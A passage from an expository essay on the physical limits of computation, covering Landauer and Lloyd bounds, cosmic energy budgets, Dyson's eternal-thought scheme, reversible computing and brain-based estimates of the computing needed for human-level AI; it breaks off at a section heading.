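joules, where *h* = 2*πħ*. The second term shrinks as the time grows. At room temperature it falls below the first after about 6 × 10^−14 seconds, so for any realistic computation at that temperature, nearly all of the minimum cost comes from erasing.

The speed limit also depends on Lloyd's assumption that each operation must take the computer to a state fully distinguishable from the last. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system for which this is false. The system's state spreads over many steps of the calculation at once, so each state overlaps heavily with the next. However long the calculation, the system passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, and its speed for a given energy has no upper limit. Jordan concluded that a speed limit requires further assumptions, such as a maximum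 density of information. His result does not affect budgets based on the Landauer limit.

### What the universe could have computed so far

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), applied the speed limit to all the matter that could have affected us since the Big Bang. If *ρ* is the density of matter and *t* is the age of the universe, the energy within a distance *ct* is roughly *ρc*² × *c*³*t*³. Dividing by *ħ* gives the operations per second, and multiplying by *t* gives the total:

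operations ≈ *ρc*⁵*t*⁴/*ħ*.

For a density of about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic meter and an age of about 10^10 years, this comes to about 10^120 operations. Lloyd ignored factors of 2 and *π*, so only the rough size of the number is meaningful. The same matter could store about 10^90 bits. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) instead gives 10^120 bits, which Lloyd reached by including information that gravity might store.

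Lloyd interprets these numbers in three ways. They are the most computing that all the matter in the universe could have done so far, and the least that a quantum computer would need to do to simulate the universe's whole history. If one regards the universe as a computer, they are also the amount of computing it has done. This last interpretation is controversial, but only the first is necessary for a computation budget. For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all human-made computers together had performed no more than about 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote.

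The number depends on what counts as an operation. In *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, Katz and Kotler (2026) imagined a universe full of classical computing elements about 10^−35 meters apart, the scale at which quantum theory and gravity conflict. If each element had worked as fast as the speed of light allows since the Big Bang, together they would have performed about 2^806 operations, or roughly 10^243. Katz and Kotler explain that they counted classical operations, while Lloyd counted quantum ones. They also did not assign an energy requirement to each operation, so their total does not show how many operations a civilization could perform with a given amount of energy.

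### How much energy a civilization could collect

How much a civilization can still compute depends on the energy it can collect from now on. Krauss and Starkman argued in 2000 that this energy is finite. In 2004 they calculated the amount for a universe with a cosmological constant in *Universal Limits on Computation*.

They imagined a civilization that sends self-copying probes in every direction at nearly the speed of light. Wherever the probes find matter, they build machines that turn all of it into radiation, for example by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost immediately, and beam the radiation home. Sending the matter itself would waste more energy, because the expansion of space reduces a moving object's kinetic energy faster than it reduces the energy of light.

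The expansion also limits the distance from which a probe can send radiation home. Let *x* be the present distance to some matter, as a fraction of the distance to the event horizon. If the expansion is exponential, cosmic distances will have grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*) when a probe arrives there, and by 1/(1 − 2*x*) when the radiation gets home. At *x* = 1/2 the second factor becomes infinite, so the radiation never gets home. A civilization can therefore use only the matter within half the distance to the horizon. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, this is (1/2)³ = 1/8 of the matter inside the horizon today.

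The expansion stretches the radiation on its way back, which reduces its energy. Radiation sent from a fraction *x* of the way to the horizon arrives with (1 − 2*x*)/(1 − *x*) of its original energy, which is 89 percent at *x* = 0.1 and a third at *x* = 0.4. Krauss and Starkman added up the contributions from all distances out to *x* and found that the total is *x*³(1 − *x*)³ times the energy of all the matter inside the horizon. At *x* = 1/2, this is 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64.

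The matter inside the horizon has an energy of *Ω*ₘ*c*⁵/(2*GH*), where *Ω*ₘ is matter's share of the universe's total energy, *c* is the speed of light, *G* is the gravitational constant and *H* is the expansion rate. This is about 2.2 × 10^69 joules. Dividing by 64 gives about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, the most the civilization could ever collect in one place. Riedinger independently estimated the energy of the matter inside the horizon at 4.6 × 10^69 joules, about twice as much, mainly by using the slower expansion rate expected in the far future.

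### From energy to bits

The cost of an erasure depends on the temperature, so Krauss and Starkman used the lowest temperature that space will ever reach. An event horizon radiates faintly, much as a black hole does. With a cosmological constant, this radiation has a temperature of

*T* = *ħH*/(2*πk*),

or about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin. This is the horizon temperature. A computer could get colder only with a refrigerator, which would use at least as much energy as the colder computer saved.

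At the horizon temperature, erasing a bit takes about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules. Dividing 3.5 × 10^67 joules by this amount gives Krauss and Starkman's limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits. They got the same answer by calculating the largest entropy that the collected energy could have at that temperature.

Krauss and Starkman's limit is about a hundredth of the event horizon's entropy, which *The problem of what exists* puts at the equivalent of about 10^122 bits. That entropy might seem to be the natural maximum, but the limit is lower because most of the energy inside the horizon can never reach a central computer.

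Krauss and Starkman also noticed that their limit for the future is close to Lloyd's figure for the past. The two are close because the age of the universe is currently about 1/*H*, and substituting this makes both results *c*⁵/(*ħGH*²) times a fairly small number. This doesn't mean the universe has used up half of its total supply of operations, because Lloyd counted operations allowed by the speed limit, while Krauss and Starkman counted erasures.

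### Computing where the matter is

A civilization could avoid the losses on the journey home by leaving the energy where it is. The probes would build computers out of local matter, and only the results would travel back. But each computer would have to send its results before it lost contact with home. At a fraction *x* of the distance to the horizon, it would have a working time of

(1/*H*) × ln[(1 − *x*)/*x*].

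Since 1/*H* is about 14 billion years, a computer a tenth of the way to the horizon would have about 31 billion years, and a computer four tenths of the way would have less than 6 billion. Using the speed limit and assuming that each operation processes about one bit, Krauss and Starkman found that all these computers together could process about a sixth as many bits as a central computer with unlimited time.

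Even this comparison is too favorable to the distributed computers, because the speed limit doesn't account for the energy needed to erase bits. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that neighboring groups of galaxies will lose contact with ours in about 150 billion years. The background radiation will then be about 6,000 times colder than its present 2.7 kelvin, but that is still about 10^26 times the horizon temperature. A distant computer would therefore need at least 10^26 times as much energy to erase each bit as a computer at home that could wait for space to cool.

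### What the limit assumes

Krauss and Starkman called their limit optimistic, and several of its assumptions are indeed too generous:

- **The probes travel at nearly the speed of light.** At a tenth of that speed, they could collect energy from only one eleventh of the distance to the horizon, and the total would fall by a factor of about 100.
- **The probes leave now.** By Ord's estimates, a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of range. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20 percent, and one of ten billion years about 80 percent.
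- **The machines turn all matter into energy.** Ord notes that 98 percent of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between galaxies. Dropping the other 2 percent into black holes would release about 5.7 percent of its energy. Together, these restrictions reduce the total by a factor of about 900.
- **The civilization can store the energy.** The store would have the mass of about 2 × 10^20 Suns. It would have to be more than 120 million light years across, or it would collapse into a black hole.
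- **A computer can work at the horizon temperature.** Ord doubts that reliable hardware could run at anything close to it. Heat radiation that cold has a typical wavelength longer than the distance to the horizon, so it is unclear how a computer could get rid of its heat. Vakili also distinguishes the horizon temperature from that of a physical material that could absorb heat from a memory.

Other assumptions make the limit too strict:

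- **The expansion is already exponential.** Matter still slows the expansion a little, and Krauss and Starkman calculated that allowing for this would roughly double the energy.
- **Matter thins out on the way.** Their sum reduces the density of matter as space expands but leaves the volume of each region unchanged. In fact, the region grows and the amount of matter in it stays the same. Correcting this raises the fraction from 1/64 to about 1/22, nearly three times as much.
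- **Everything has to come home.** If separate colonies each did their own computing and never combined the results, they could together use all the matter inside the horizon, or 64 times the energy in the original calculation. This would not help with a single computation that needed all its energy in one place.
- **Every operation erases a bit.** Reversible computers would get more operations from the same energy. But Reilly and Lloyd point out that any real computer makes errors, and the number of bits it must erase to correct them grows in proportion to the length of the computation.
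- **Dark energy is of no use as fuel.** Nobody knows a way to extract it. If there were one, Ord notes, the supply would grow without limit as space expanded.

The assumption that dark energy is constant could be wrong in either direction. If *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, stays above −1, the expansion rate keeps falling. Vakili's formulas then imply that the energy needed to erase a bit at the horizon temperature falls in inverse proportion to the age of the universe, so the limit is too low. If *w* is below −1, the horizon gets warmer with time and the limit is too high. It is then better to compute early, and Krauss and Starkman found that distributed computers could outperform a central one by a factor of up to 10^10 if *w* were −1.2.

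Apart from dark energy and reversible computing, the corrections that would lower the estimate are modest. Slower probes and a realistic use of matter would reduce the budget by a factor of about 10^5, which still leaves about 10^115 erasures. Temperature affects the budget far more than any of these factors.

### A ladder of budgets

The table shows how the number of possible operations depends on the energy supply and the temperature. The number of erasures is each energy divided by the Landauer limit at the given temperature. The last column divides that number by 10^4 to allow for the many erasures in a floating-point calculation. The energies for the data center and the Sun come from Riedinger, and the figure for the Milky Way uses Ord's estimate of its brightness, 4 × 10^37 watts.

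| Source of energy | Energy in joules | Temperature | Bit erasures | Floating-point operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 65-megawatt data center for five years | 10^16 | 300 K | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^32 |
| The Sun's remaining output, over about 5 billion years | 8 × 10^43 | 300 K | 3 × 10^64 | 3 × 10^60 |
| The Milky Way's starlight for a trillion years | 10^57 | 300 K | 4 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^73 |
| All the energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation | 3.5 × 10^67 | 300 K | 10^88 | 10^84 |
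| The same energy at the horizon temperature | 3.5 × 10^67 | 3 × 10^−30 K | 10^120 | 10^116 |

These are budgets for perfectly efficient computers. With today's transistors, the room-temperature figures would be about 35,000 times smaller.

The last two rows use the same energy, and the factor of 10^32 between them comes entirely from the difference in temperature. The 10^120 figure therefore depends mostly on computing in extreme cold, which nobody has shown to be possible. It would also require a long wait, since Ord estimates that space will take about 1.4 trillion years to cool to its lowest temperature. At that temperature, Riedinger's formula implies that a computation must last about 200 billion years before the energy needed for speed falls below the energy needed for erasing. For a civilization that computes at ordinary temperatures, the maximum is 10^88 operations.

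A civilization that develops slowly might have less energy available. If it has not left our group of galaxies after 150 billion years, the Milky Way's row is a better estimate than either of the last two rows, although burning or converting the galaxy's matter would yield more energy than starlight alone. If the universe instead collapses about 20 billion years from now, as Luu and colleagues proposed, distances would never exceed 1.69 times their present size. The background radiation would never cool below about 1.6 kelvin, and the budget of 10^120 would never be available.

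Some tasks that are easy to describe need far more operations than even the largest energy supply allows. Riedinger considers a computer that searches for a 256-bit secret key by testing one possibility after another. There are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A conventional computer using all the Sun's remaining energy output, in surroundings as cold as today's cosmic background radiation, would have about a 3 in 100 billion chance of finding the right one.

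More energy does little to extend a key search, because each extra binary digit doubles the work. At room temperature, all the energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation would allow about 4 × 10^23 times as many operations as the Sun's output, but this would add only 78 digits to the longest key that the computer could search. Even 10^120 operations would be enough only for a key of about 399 digits. A quantum computer could search much longer keys, but Riedinger estimates that it would fail beyond about 830 digits, even if it had all the energy of the matter inside the horizon and could run until the last stars formed.

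## Whether computing could go on without end

A finite store of energy could power endless computing if the energy needed for each operation kept falling fast enough. The total energy used would then stay finite, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. Physicists have proposed several ways to do this, most of which rely on a universe that keeps getting colder or on computers that erase very little information.

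### Dyson's scheme

In 1979, before anyone knew that the universe's expansion is accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that thinking depends on a brain's structure and not on its material, so minds could move into colder hardware as the universe cools. If thinking required flesh and blood, it would also require warmth, and the energy to provide that warmth would run out.

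Dyson then proposed a scaling rule. An otherwise exact copy of a thinking creature, with every energy halved and surroundings at half the temperature, should think the same thoughts at half the speed, because in quantum mechanics a system's energy determines how fast it changes. Nobody can test this rule at present. It applies to a new creature adapted to the lower temperature, not to a real animal that gets cold.

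Under this rule, a creature's speed of thought is proportional to the temperature *T*, and the power it uses is proportional to *T*². One factor of *T* comes from the speed of thought, and the other from the energy needed to get rid of each bit of entropy. At a tenth of the temperature, a creature thinks a tenth as fast on a hundredth of the power, so each thought takes a tenth of the energy.

Suppose that the creature lowers its temperature in proportion to *t*^(−*α*), where *t* is the age of the universe divided by its present age. The number of thoughts between now and *t* is then proportional to

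∫ *s*^(−*α*) d*s* = (*t*^(1−*α*) − 1)/(1 − *α*),

with the integral running from 1 to *t*. This grows without limit if *α* is less than 1. (If *α* is exactly 1, the integral is ln *t*, which also has no limit.) The energy used is proportional to

∫ *s*^(−2*α*) d*s* = (1 − *t*^(1−2*α*))/(2*α* − 1),

which never exceeds 1/(2*α* − 1) if *α* is greater than 1/2. So if *α* is above 1/2 and at most 1, a finite amount of energy pays for an infinite number of thoughts. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), call the requirement of endless thought on finite energy "Dyson's condition".

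If the creature stayed at its present temperature for 14 billion years, it would have one unit of thought and use one unit of energy. With *α* = 3/4, it will have had 36 units of thought and used 1.98 units of energy when the universe is 10,000 times its present age. At 100 million times the present age, it will have had 396 units of thought but still used just under 2 units of energy.

### Why the creature has to hibernate

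A creature in empty space can lose heat only by radiating it. Dyson showed that the most power a given number of electrons can radiate falls as *T*³, where *T* is the creature's temperature, while the rate at which thinking produces heat falls only as *T*². Below about 10^−12 kelvin × *Q*/*N*, the creature therefore produces heat faster than it can radiate it. Here *Q* is the entropy in bits that the creature produces in one moment of consciousness, and *N* is the number of electrons available to radiate.

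A person gives off about 200 watts at about 300 kelvin. If a moment of consciousness lasts a second, *Q* is about 10^23 bits for one person and 10^33 for humanity. Earth's living things contain about 10^42 electrons, so a society like ours could not go below about 10^−21 kelvin. It could lower this limit by adding electrons or simplifying itself, but only up to a point. Once the temperature stops falling, the society uses energy at a constant rate and eventually exhausts any finite supply.

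Dyson's solution was hibernation. A hibernating creature stops thinking, but its radiator continues to shed the heat from its last active period. If the creature is awake for a fraction *g* of the time, its minimum temperature falls in proportion to *g*. Suppose that both *g* and the temperature *T* fall as *t*^(−*p*). The average rate of thinking is proportional to *gT*, so it falls as *t*^(−2*p*), and the average rate of energy use is proportional to *gT*², so it falls as *t*^(−3*p*). Over infinite time, total thinking is infinite if *p* is at most 1/2, and total energy use is finite if *p* is above 1/3. Both conditions hold when 1/3 < *p* ≤ 1/2.

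In Dyson's example, *p* = 3/8, the creature would be awake for a thousandth of the time when the universe is 100 million times its present age. He calculated that a society as complex as today's humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules to continue forever, the amount of energy the Sun radiates in a few hours.

### The objections of Krauss and Starkman

The scheme requires a universe that cools toward absolute zero. With a cosmological constant, space never gets colder than the horizon temperature. Krauss and Starkman pointed out that the creature's radiator would warm up to that temperature no matter how long the creature slept. The energy needed for each thought would stop falling, and the number of thoughts would be finite.

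*Scientific Eschatology*, by Noyes and Lindesay, suggests that an advanced society could run an engine forever by focusing the horizon's heat on a boiler hotter than the horizon. This conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics, because heat does not flow by itself from the horizon to something hotter.

Krauss and Starkman's other objections apply even if space cools forever. One concerns the alarm clock that ends each hibernation. The clock uses energy and, like the creature, has a minimum working temperature. It can also break, in which case the creature never wakes to repair it. If the chance of a breakdown is one in a million per sleep, the creature has a 37 percent chance of surviving a million sleeps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million. The creature would have a chance of lasting forever only if its clocks became more reliable with each sleep, quickly enough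 for all the future risks to add up to a finite number. Krauss and Starkman argued that clocks made from a finite amount of matter cannot keep improving this way, because their expected time to failure may be enormous but has a limit.

Krauss and Starkman also objected that memory is finite. A civilization with limited matter can store only so many bits, so it must erase old ones to make room for new ones, and each erasure gives off heat. A finite object can lose heat only until it reaches its state of lowest energy. They argued that it has only a finite number of states to pass through on the way, so it can perform only a finite number of erasures.

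Dyson replied that these objections assume life is digital. A digital memory stores each bit in a separate element, so its capacity depends on the number of atoms. An analog memory stores information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, and holds as many digits as someone can measure. In the universe Dyson had in mind, the number of measurable digits would grow extremely slowly, with the logarithm of time. If capacity were proportional to the logarithm of the universe's age in years, it would double between 10^10 and 10^20 years, and double again by 10^40 years. Vaas (2006), in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, describes the dispute as unresolved because nobody knows whether life is fundamentally analog or digital. If it is analog, he writes, finite energy could be enough and the alarm clocks would not have to fail.

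A cosmological constant rules out Dyson's reply too. Noyes and Lindesay observe that the region inside an event horizon has a finite maximum entropy, so it can hold only a finite amount of information in any form. The distant stars would also disappear from view, making it impossible to measure the angles between them. Dyson's reply therefore helps only if dark energy eventually weakens.

### If dark energy weakens

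Freese and Kinney worked out how much weakening would be enough. The horizon temperature is proportional to the expansion rate *H*, so the question is how quickly *H* falls. If dark energy has a constant *w*, then

d*H*/d*t* = −(3/2)(1 + *w*)*H*².

With *w* = −1, the right side is zero and the temperature never changes. With any larger value, *H* eventually falls as 1/*t*. The universe would then cool quickly enough for Dyson's hibernating creature, which only has to cool a little faster than *t*^(−1/3). Endless life on finite energy is then possible for every constant *w* above −1, including values that keep the expansion accelerating forever.

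They also considered dark energy in the form of a slowly changing field *φ* whose energy is proportional to *φ*^*n*, with *n* negative. The horizon temperature then falls as *t*^(−|*n*|/(4 + |*n*|)). Dyson's scheme needs it to fall faster than *t*^(−1/3), which requires *n* to be below −2. If *n* were −1, the temperature would still approach zero, but only as *t*^(−1/5), which is too slow.

Freese and Kinney thought a growing horizon also answers the objection about the state of lowest energy. Nothing inside a horizon can have a wavelength longer than the distance to that horizon, which sets a minimum energy. As the horizon moves outward, states of lower energy become available, so a creature could keep giving off heat. They called this argument speculative and were unsure whether a system that keeps gaining states counts as finite. They also accepted that memory stays finite as long as the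 expansion accelerates, because the material to build more has moved out of reach.

Quantum computers would not change the condition. Even on the generous assumption that they could reduce a mind's complexity from *Q* to log₂ *Q*, Freese and Kinney found that this would only multiply the energy required by a smaller constant, which would leave an infinite total infinite.

The evidence that dark energy is changing is still too weak to give a clear answer. If *w* stayed at Abbott and colleagues' value of −0.82, the horizon temperature would halve in roughly 50 billion years and continue toward zero. If the formula they fitted also held in the future, the expansion would stop accelerating, giving the kind of universe Dyson assumed. But dark energy could also weaken for a while and then settle at a constant density, which would bring back a minimum temperature. Or it could be masking a negative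 cosmological constant, in which case the universe would collapse.

More precise measurements may never show whether computing could go on without end. If dark energy's equation-of-state parameter, *w*, were constant at −0.9999, the horizon temperature would take about 10^14 years to halve. Computing could continue forever in that universe but not in one with *w* = −1, yet today the two would look almost identical.

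### Computing without erasing

Reversible computation avoids the Landauer limit by erasing no information, so it could in principle use almost no energy even before the universe cools further.

*Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) showed that a general-purpose computer can work reversibly at every step. It first does the calculation, recording every intermediate result. It then copies the answer onto blank memory and runs the whole calculation backward, which restores the working memory to its original state. To add a thousand numbers, for example, it would store each subtotal, copy the final total, and then use subtraction to remove the subtotals one by one. It would end up with the original numbers, the total and a clear workspace, whereas an ordinary computer would have overwritten about a thousand subtotals.

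Copying and uncopying need not dissipate energy, because each exactly undoes the other and no information is lost. Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that adding *x* to an empty register makes a copy of *x*, and subtracting *x* from the register clears it again.

Idealized machines of this kind exist in theory. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, reviewed a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli that computes at a finite speed with no energy loss and no errors. It computes through collisions between hard balls and must be perfectly isolated from outside disturbances. Bennett's own designs tolerate heat. Random thermal motion carries their parts back and forth through the steps of the calculation, and a weak push makes them drift forward. The energy lost per step approaches zero as the drift slows.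 Living cells copy DNA into RNA in much the same way.

Real hardware makes errors, and correcting them takes energy. Bits flip at random, and restoring one leaves behind information about the error. The computer can move that information to spare memory, but the spare memory eventually fills up and has to be erased. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) explains that cold, heavy memory elements make errors much rarer but don't eliminate them. Heat flips bits less often as the temperature falls, but below about 10^−8 kelvin most errors come from quantum tunneling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Over about 10^65 years, tunneling would make solid matter flow like a liquid, and the computer would lose its shape unless something repaired it.

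Erasing data also uses energy. Running a calculation backward clears the intermediate results but leaves the answer, so a computer that keeps producing answers eventually fills its memory and must either stop or erase something. Krauss and Starkman concluded that a finite computer can run forever without erasing anything only by reshuffling the same data.

A reversible computer could still perform far more operations within the same limit on erasures. If it had to erase one bit for every billion operations, the limit of 10^120 erasures would allow 10^129 operations. But the number of operations would remain finite unless the number of erasures per operation fell toward zero. In 2011 Bennett described the thermodynamics of error correction as still in its infancy, so nobody can yet say how far erasure could be reduced.

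### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggested that astronomers see no alien civilizations because advanced ones might be "aestivating", as animals do when they sleep through a hot season. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and once the universe cools to the horizon temperature, a joule can erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. A civilization that waited could therefore get more computation from the mass of the Earth than it could get now from the mass of the whole observable universe.

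The practical gain would be smaller, because once tunneling causes most errors, further cooling doesn't make memory more reliable. Space will cool to that point, 10^−8 kelvin, in about 270 billion years, and a joule will then allow a few hundred million times as many erasures as it does now. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that a civilization using the ordinary matter of one supercluster could perform about 10^93 erasures at that temperature. At 10^−30 kelvin it could perform about 10^115, but radiating away the heat of each one would take about 10^17 years. Performing them one after another would take 10^132 years, far longer than the largest black holes will last.

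In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson replied that there is no need to wait. They argued that the proposal tacitly assumed that a computer must release its waste heat into the background radiation of space, but today's universe is full of other things that can absorb entropy. They measured a system's capacity to do so as the difference between the entropy it has and the most it could have with the same energy. Each bit of that difference lets the system absorb one erased bit at any time, whatever the temperature of space.

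Suppose, for example, that two bodies start at 600 and 300 kelvin, and that each needs 1 joule to warm by 1 kelvin. If an engine between them powers the erasures and all the waste heat stays in the two bodies, they end up at 450 kelvin. Their total entropy has then risen by ln(450²/(600 × 300)), or about 0.12 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase about 10^22 bits. The temperature of space doesn't appear in the calculation, so waiting for space to cool would not increase the number of bits that could be erased.

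Waiting pays only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then the one between this matter and the colder background. If *β* is the ratio of their temperatures and *C* is the matter's heat capacity, the number of possible erasures is

*C*/(*k* ln 2) × (*β* − 1 − ln *β*).

Suppose the matter and the background start at the same temperature and the background then cools by half. The expression in brackets is 0.31 for a civilization that waits until the end of the cooling. For one that acts after every 1 percent drop, it is only about 0.00005 each time, or 0.0035 in total, because the civilization uses up each temperature difference while it is still small. If the civilization waits until the background is 10^30 times colder, the value is about 10^30, the gain Sandberg and colleagues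 had in mind.

Even then, a civilization could put off waiting by enclosing some of the background radiation in large containers and storing more entropy there. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model is simple. It treats the background as an unlimited store for heat, although only a finite amount of radiation is within reach. They are unsure whether waiting would ever be worthwhile in a more realistic universe.

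The rebuttal is convincing about the present. It implies that a civilization that keeps its waste entropy in matter it controls can do research now without giving up the far larger amount of computing that a colder universe might allow. Today's computers don't keep their waste entropy this way, but they use a negligible part of the supply.

Waiting would not make computing endless in any case. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a minimum temperature allows only a finite number of erasures. Bennett and colleagues add that a computer running at any speed loses energy to a kind of friction as well as to errors. If each step lasts a time *τ*, friction uses energy *a*/*τ* and errors that occur at a steady rate use *bτ*, where *a* and *b* depend on the hardware, so very fast and very slow steps both waste energy. The total is lowest when *τ* = √(*a*/*b*), where it equals 2√(*ab*). Unless *a* or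 *b* keeps falling toward zero, every step uses at least some fixed amount of energy, so a finite store allows only a finite number of steps.

### Infinite computing in a collapsing universe

A collapsing universe gets hotter, which seems to make endless computing even harder. Near the end, the background temperature rises as *τ*^(−2/3), where *τ* is now the time left. Dyson concluded that a creature at that temperature would need infinite energy for a finite amount of thinking, because its total thinking is the integral of *τ*^(−2/3), which is finite, and its total energy use is the integral of *τ*^(−4/3), which is infinite.

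The physicist Frank Tipler argued that infinite energy would be available. As Vaas describes it, a civilization first spreads through an entire closed universe, which is finite in size and eventually collapses. It then steers the collapse so that space shrinks faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences supply more and more power, and the civilization thinks ever faster, fitting an infinite number of thoughts into a finite time. David Deutsch defended the physics of this idea in 1997. He argued that some computer should be able to simulate every environment that physics allows, and that this would take unlimited computing.

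The scenario requires that the universe be finite and collapse, that life fill it in time, and that known physics hold at densities where physicists expect it to fail. The accelerating expansion of the universe makes a collapse less likely. Vaas adds that even if a collapse occurred, dark energy could prevent a civilization from steering it, because dark energy, as a uniform property of space, probably cannot be moved or concentrated. Luu and colleagues predict a collapse caused by a negative cosmological constant, but such a constant would make even an infinite universe collapse, and no civilization could fill an infinite universe.

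Tipler's scenario also would not help a civilization that advances too slowly to build human-level AI before the universe's last moments. The infinite computing happens in those moments, and only a civilization that already controls the universe can use it.

### Endless running and endless new results

A computer could run forever and still stop producing anything new. A memory of *M* bits has 2^*M* possible states, so a computer that follows fixed rules and receives no new information must return to an earlier state within 2^*M* steps and then repeat itself. With 10 bits, this happens within 1,024 steps. Sandberg and colleagues put the practical limit for a supercluster's matter at about 10^69 bits, so a computer that large could run for up to about 2^(10^69) steps before repeating itself. Producing new results forever therefore requires a memory that keeps growing.

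With a cosmological constant, even the universe might repeat itself. Noyes and Lindesay point out that a region of finite entropy has a finite number of states and should eventually return to any of them by chance. Vaas notes that such chance fluctuations could keep a few civilizations alive for any given length of time, although the odds fall steeply as the time increases. Neither would be progress, because a return to an earlier state erases anything learned since.

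"Indefinite" progress could mean that improvement never ends, or that there is always enough time to reach a given goal. The argument that any rate of progress is enough to reach human-level AI requires only the second meaning. Reaching human-level AI takes a finite amount of progress, so a finite memory is enough if it can hold the finished design and the knowledge that led to it.

If the universe cooled the way Dyson's scheme requires and the alarm clocks never failed, the argument would hold for any fixed amount of progress per thought. Slower progress would require more thoughts and much more time. In Dyson's example, the number of thoughts grows as *t*^(1/4), so a civilization that needed ten times as many thoughts would take about 10,000 times as long, but it would still reach the goal on a finite amount of energy. With a cosmological constant, the number of thoughts is finite, so some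 rates of progress are too slow to reach the goal.

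## How much computing human-level AI needs

Nobody knows exactly how many operations human-level AI needs. Researchers have used the human brain to estimate how much computing would be enough, since it already does human-level work. The AI systems of 2026 also show what AI can do with a known amount of computing.

### How much computing the brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain's abilities.

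He relied most on counting the operations a computer would need to reproduce what the brain's parts do. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells, and a signal crosses each one very roughly once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second.

Another method starts with the computing that machines use to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He also mentioned, but did not check, estimates based on how much information travels between brain cells.

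The last method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, a computer should not need more operations per second than that to match it. Carlsmith did not consider this argument airtight, but he doubted that the true requirement was higher.

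In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question. His figures estimate how much computing would be enough, so a well-designed machine might need less.

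In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer could already perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, 400 times Carlsmith's central figure. It lacked human abilities because nobody had the software. Modern AI software comes from training, in which a system processes enormous numbers of examples and adjusts itself after each batch. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system for a short period, so it accounts for most of the computing needed.

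### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much computing is needed to train "transformative AI". The research group Epoch AI explains this as a system whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a system might still lack some human skills, so human-level AI could need somewhat more computing.

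Cotra's smallest estimate treats a human childhood as the training run. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 in total. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She then gave less weight to amounts so small that companies could already have afforded them, since nobody had built transformative AI. The resulting median was about 10^28 operations.

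Cotra's largest estimate treats evolution as the training run. Animals with nerve cells have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Most animals at any time have been tiny, so she assumed the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a small worm, whose nervous system she estimated performs about 10^4 operations a second. With about 10^21 such creatures alive at a time, evolution performed about 10^25 operations a second, or about 10^41 in total.

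The estimates in between assume a network that performs about 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times as many as the brain. The total is then

operations = 10^16 × *H* × *N*,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *H* is how many seconds of experience the system needs before it can tell whether a change to it helped. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 adjustable numbers, called parameters. If it needs about one example for each parameter and *H* is 30 seconds, the total is about 10^32. If *H* is eight hours, as it might be for a skill that takes a working day to judge, the total is about 10^35. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty.

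| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | Machines learn about a thousandth as efficiently as a child, or somewhat worse | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, short tasks | *H* is between a second and 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | The system has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Network, medium tasks | *H* is between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
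| Network, long tasks | *H* is between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training is about as wasteful as natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The task needs more than evolution did | above 10^41 | 10% |

All of these figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

Cotra had several reasons to think that 10^41 operations would probably be enough. Nothing pushed evolution to use less computing. Populations grew as large as the food supply allowed, and an animal's survival depended so heavily on luck that it was a poor measure of the animal's abilities. Machines had also learned some of the same skills with far less computing. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations, fewer than evolution performed in a second. If that training had been only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar would have been no smarter than the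 first jellyfish-like animals.

### How the 2020 estimates have fared

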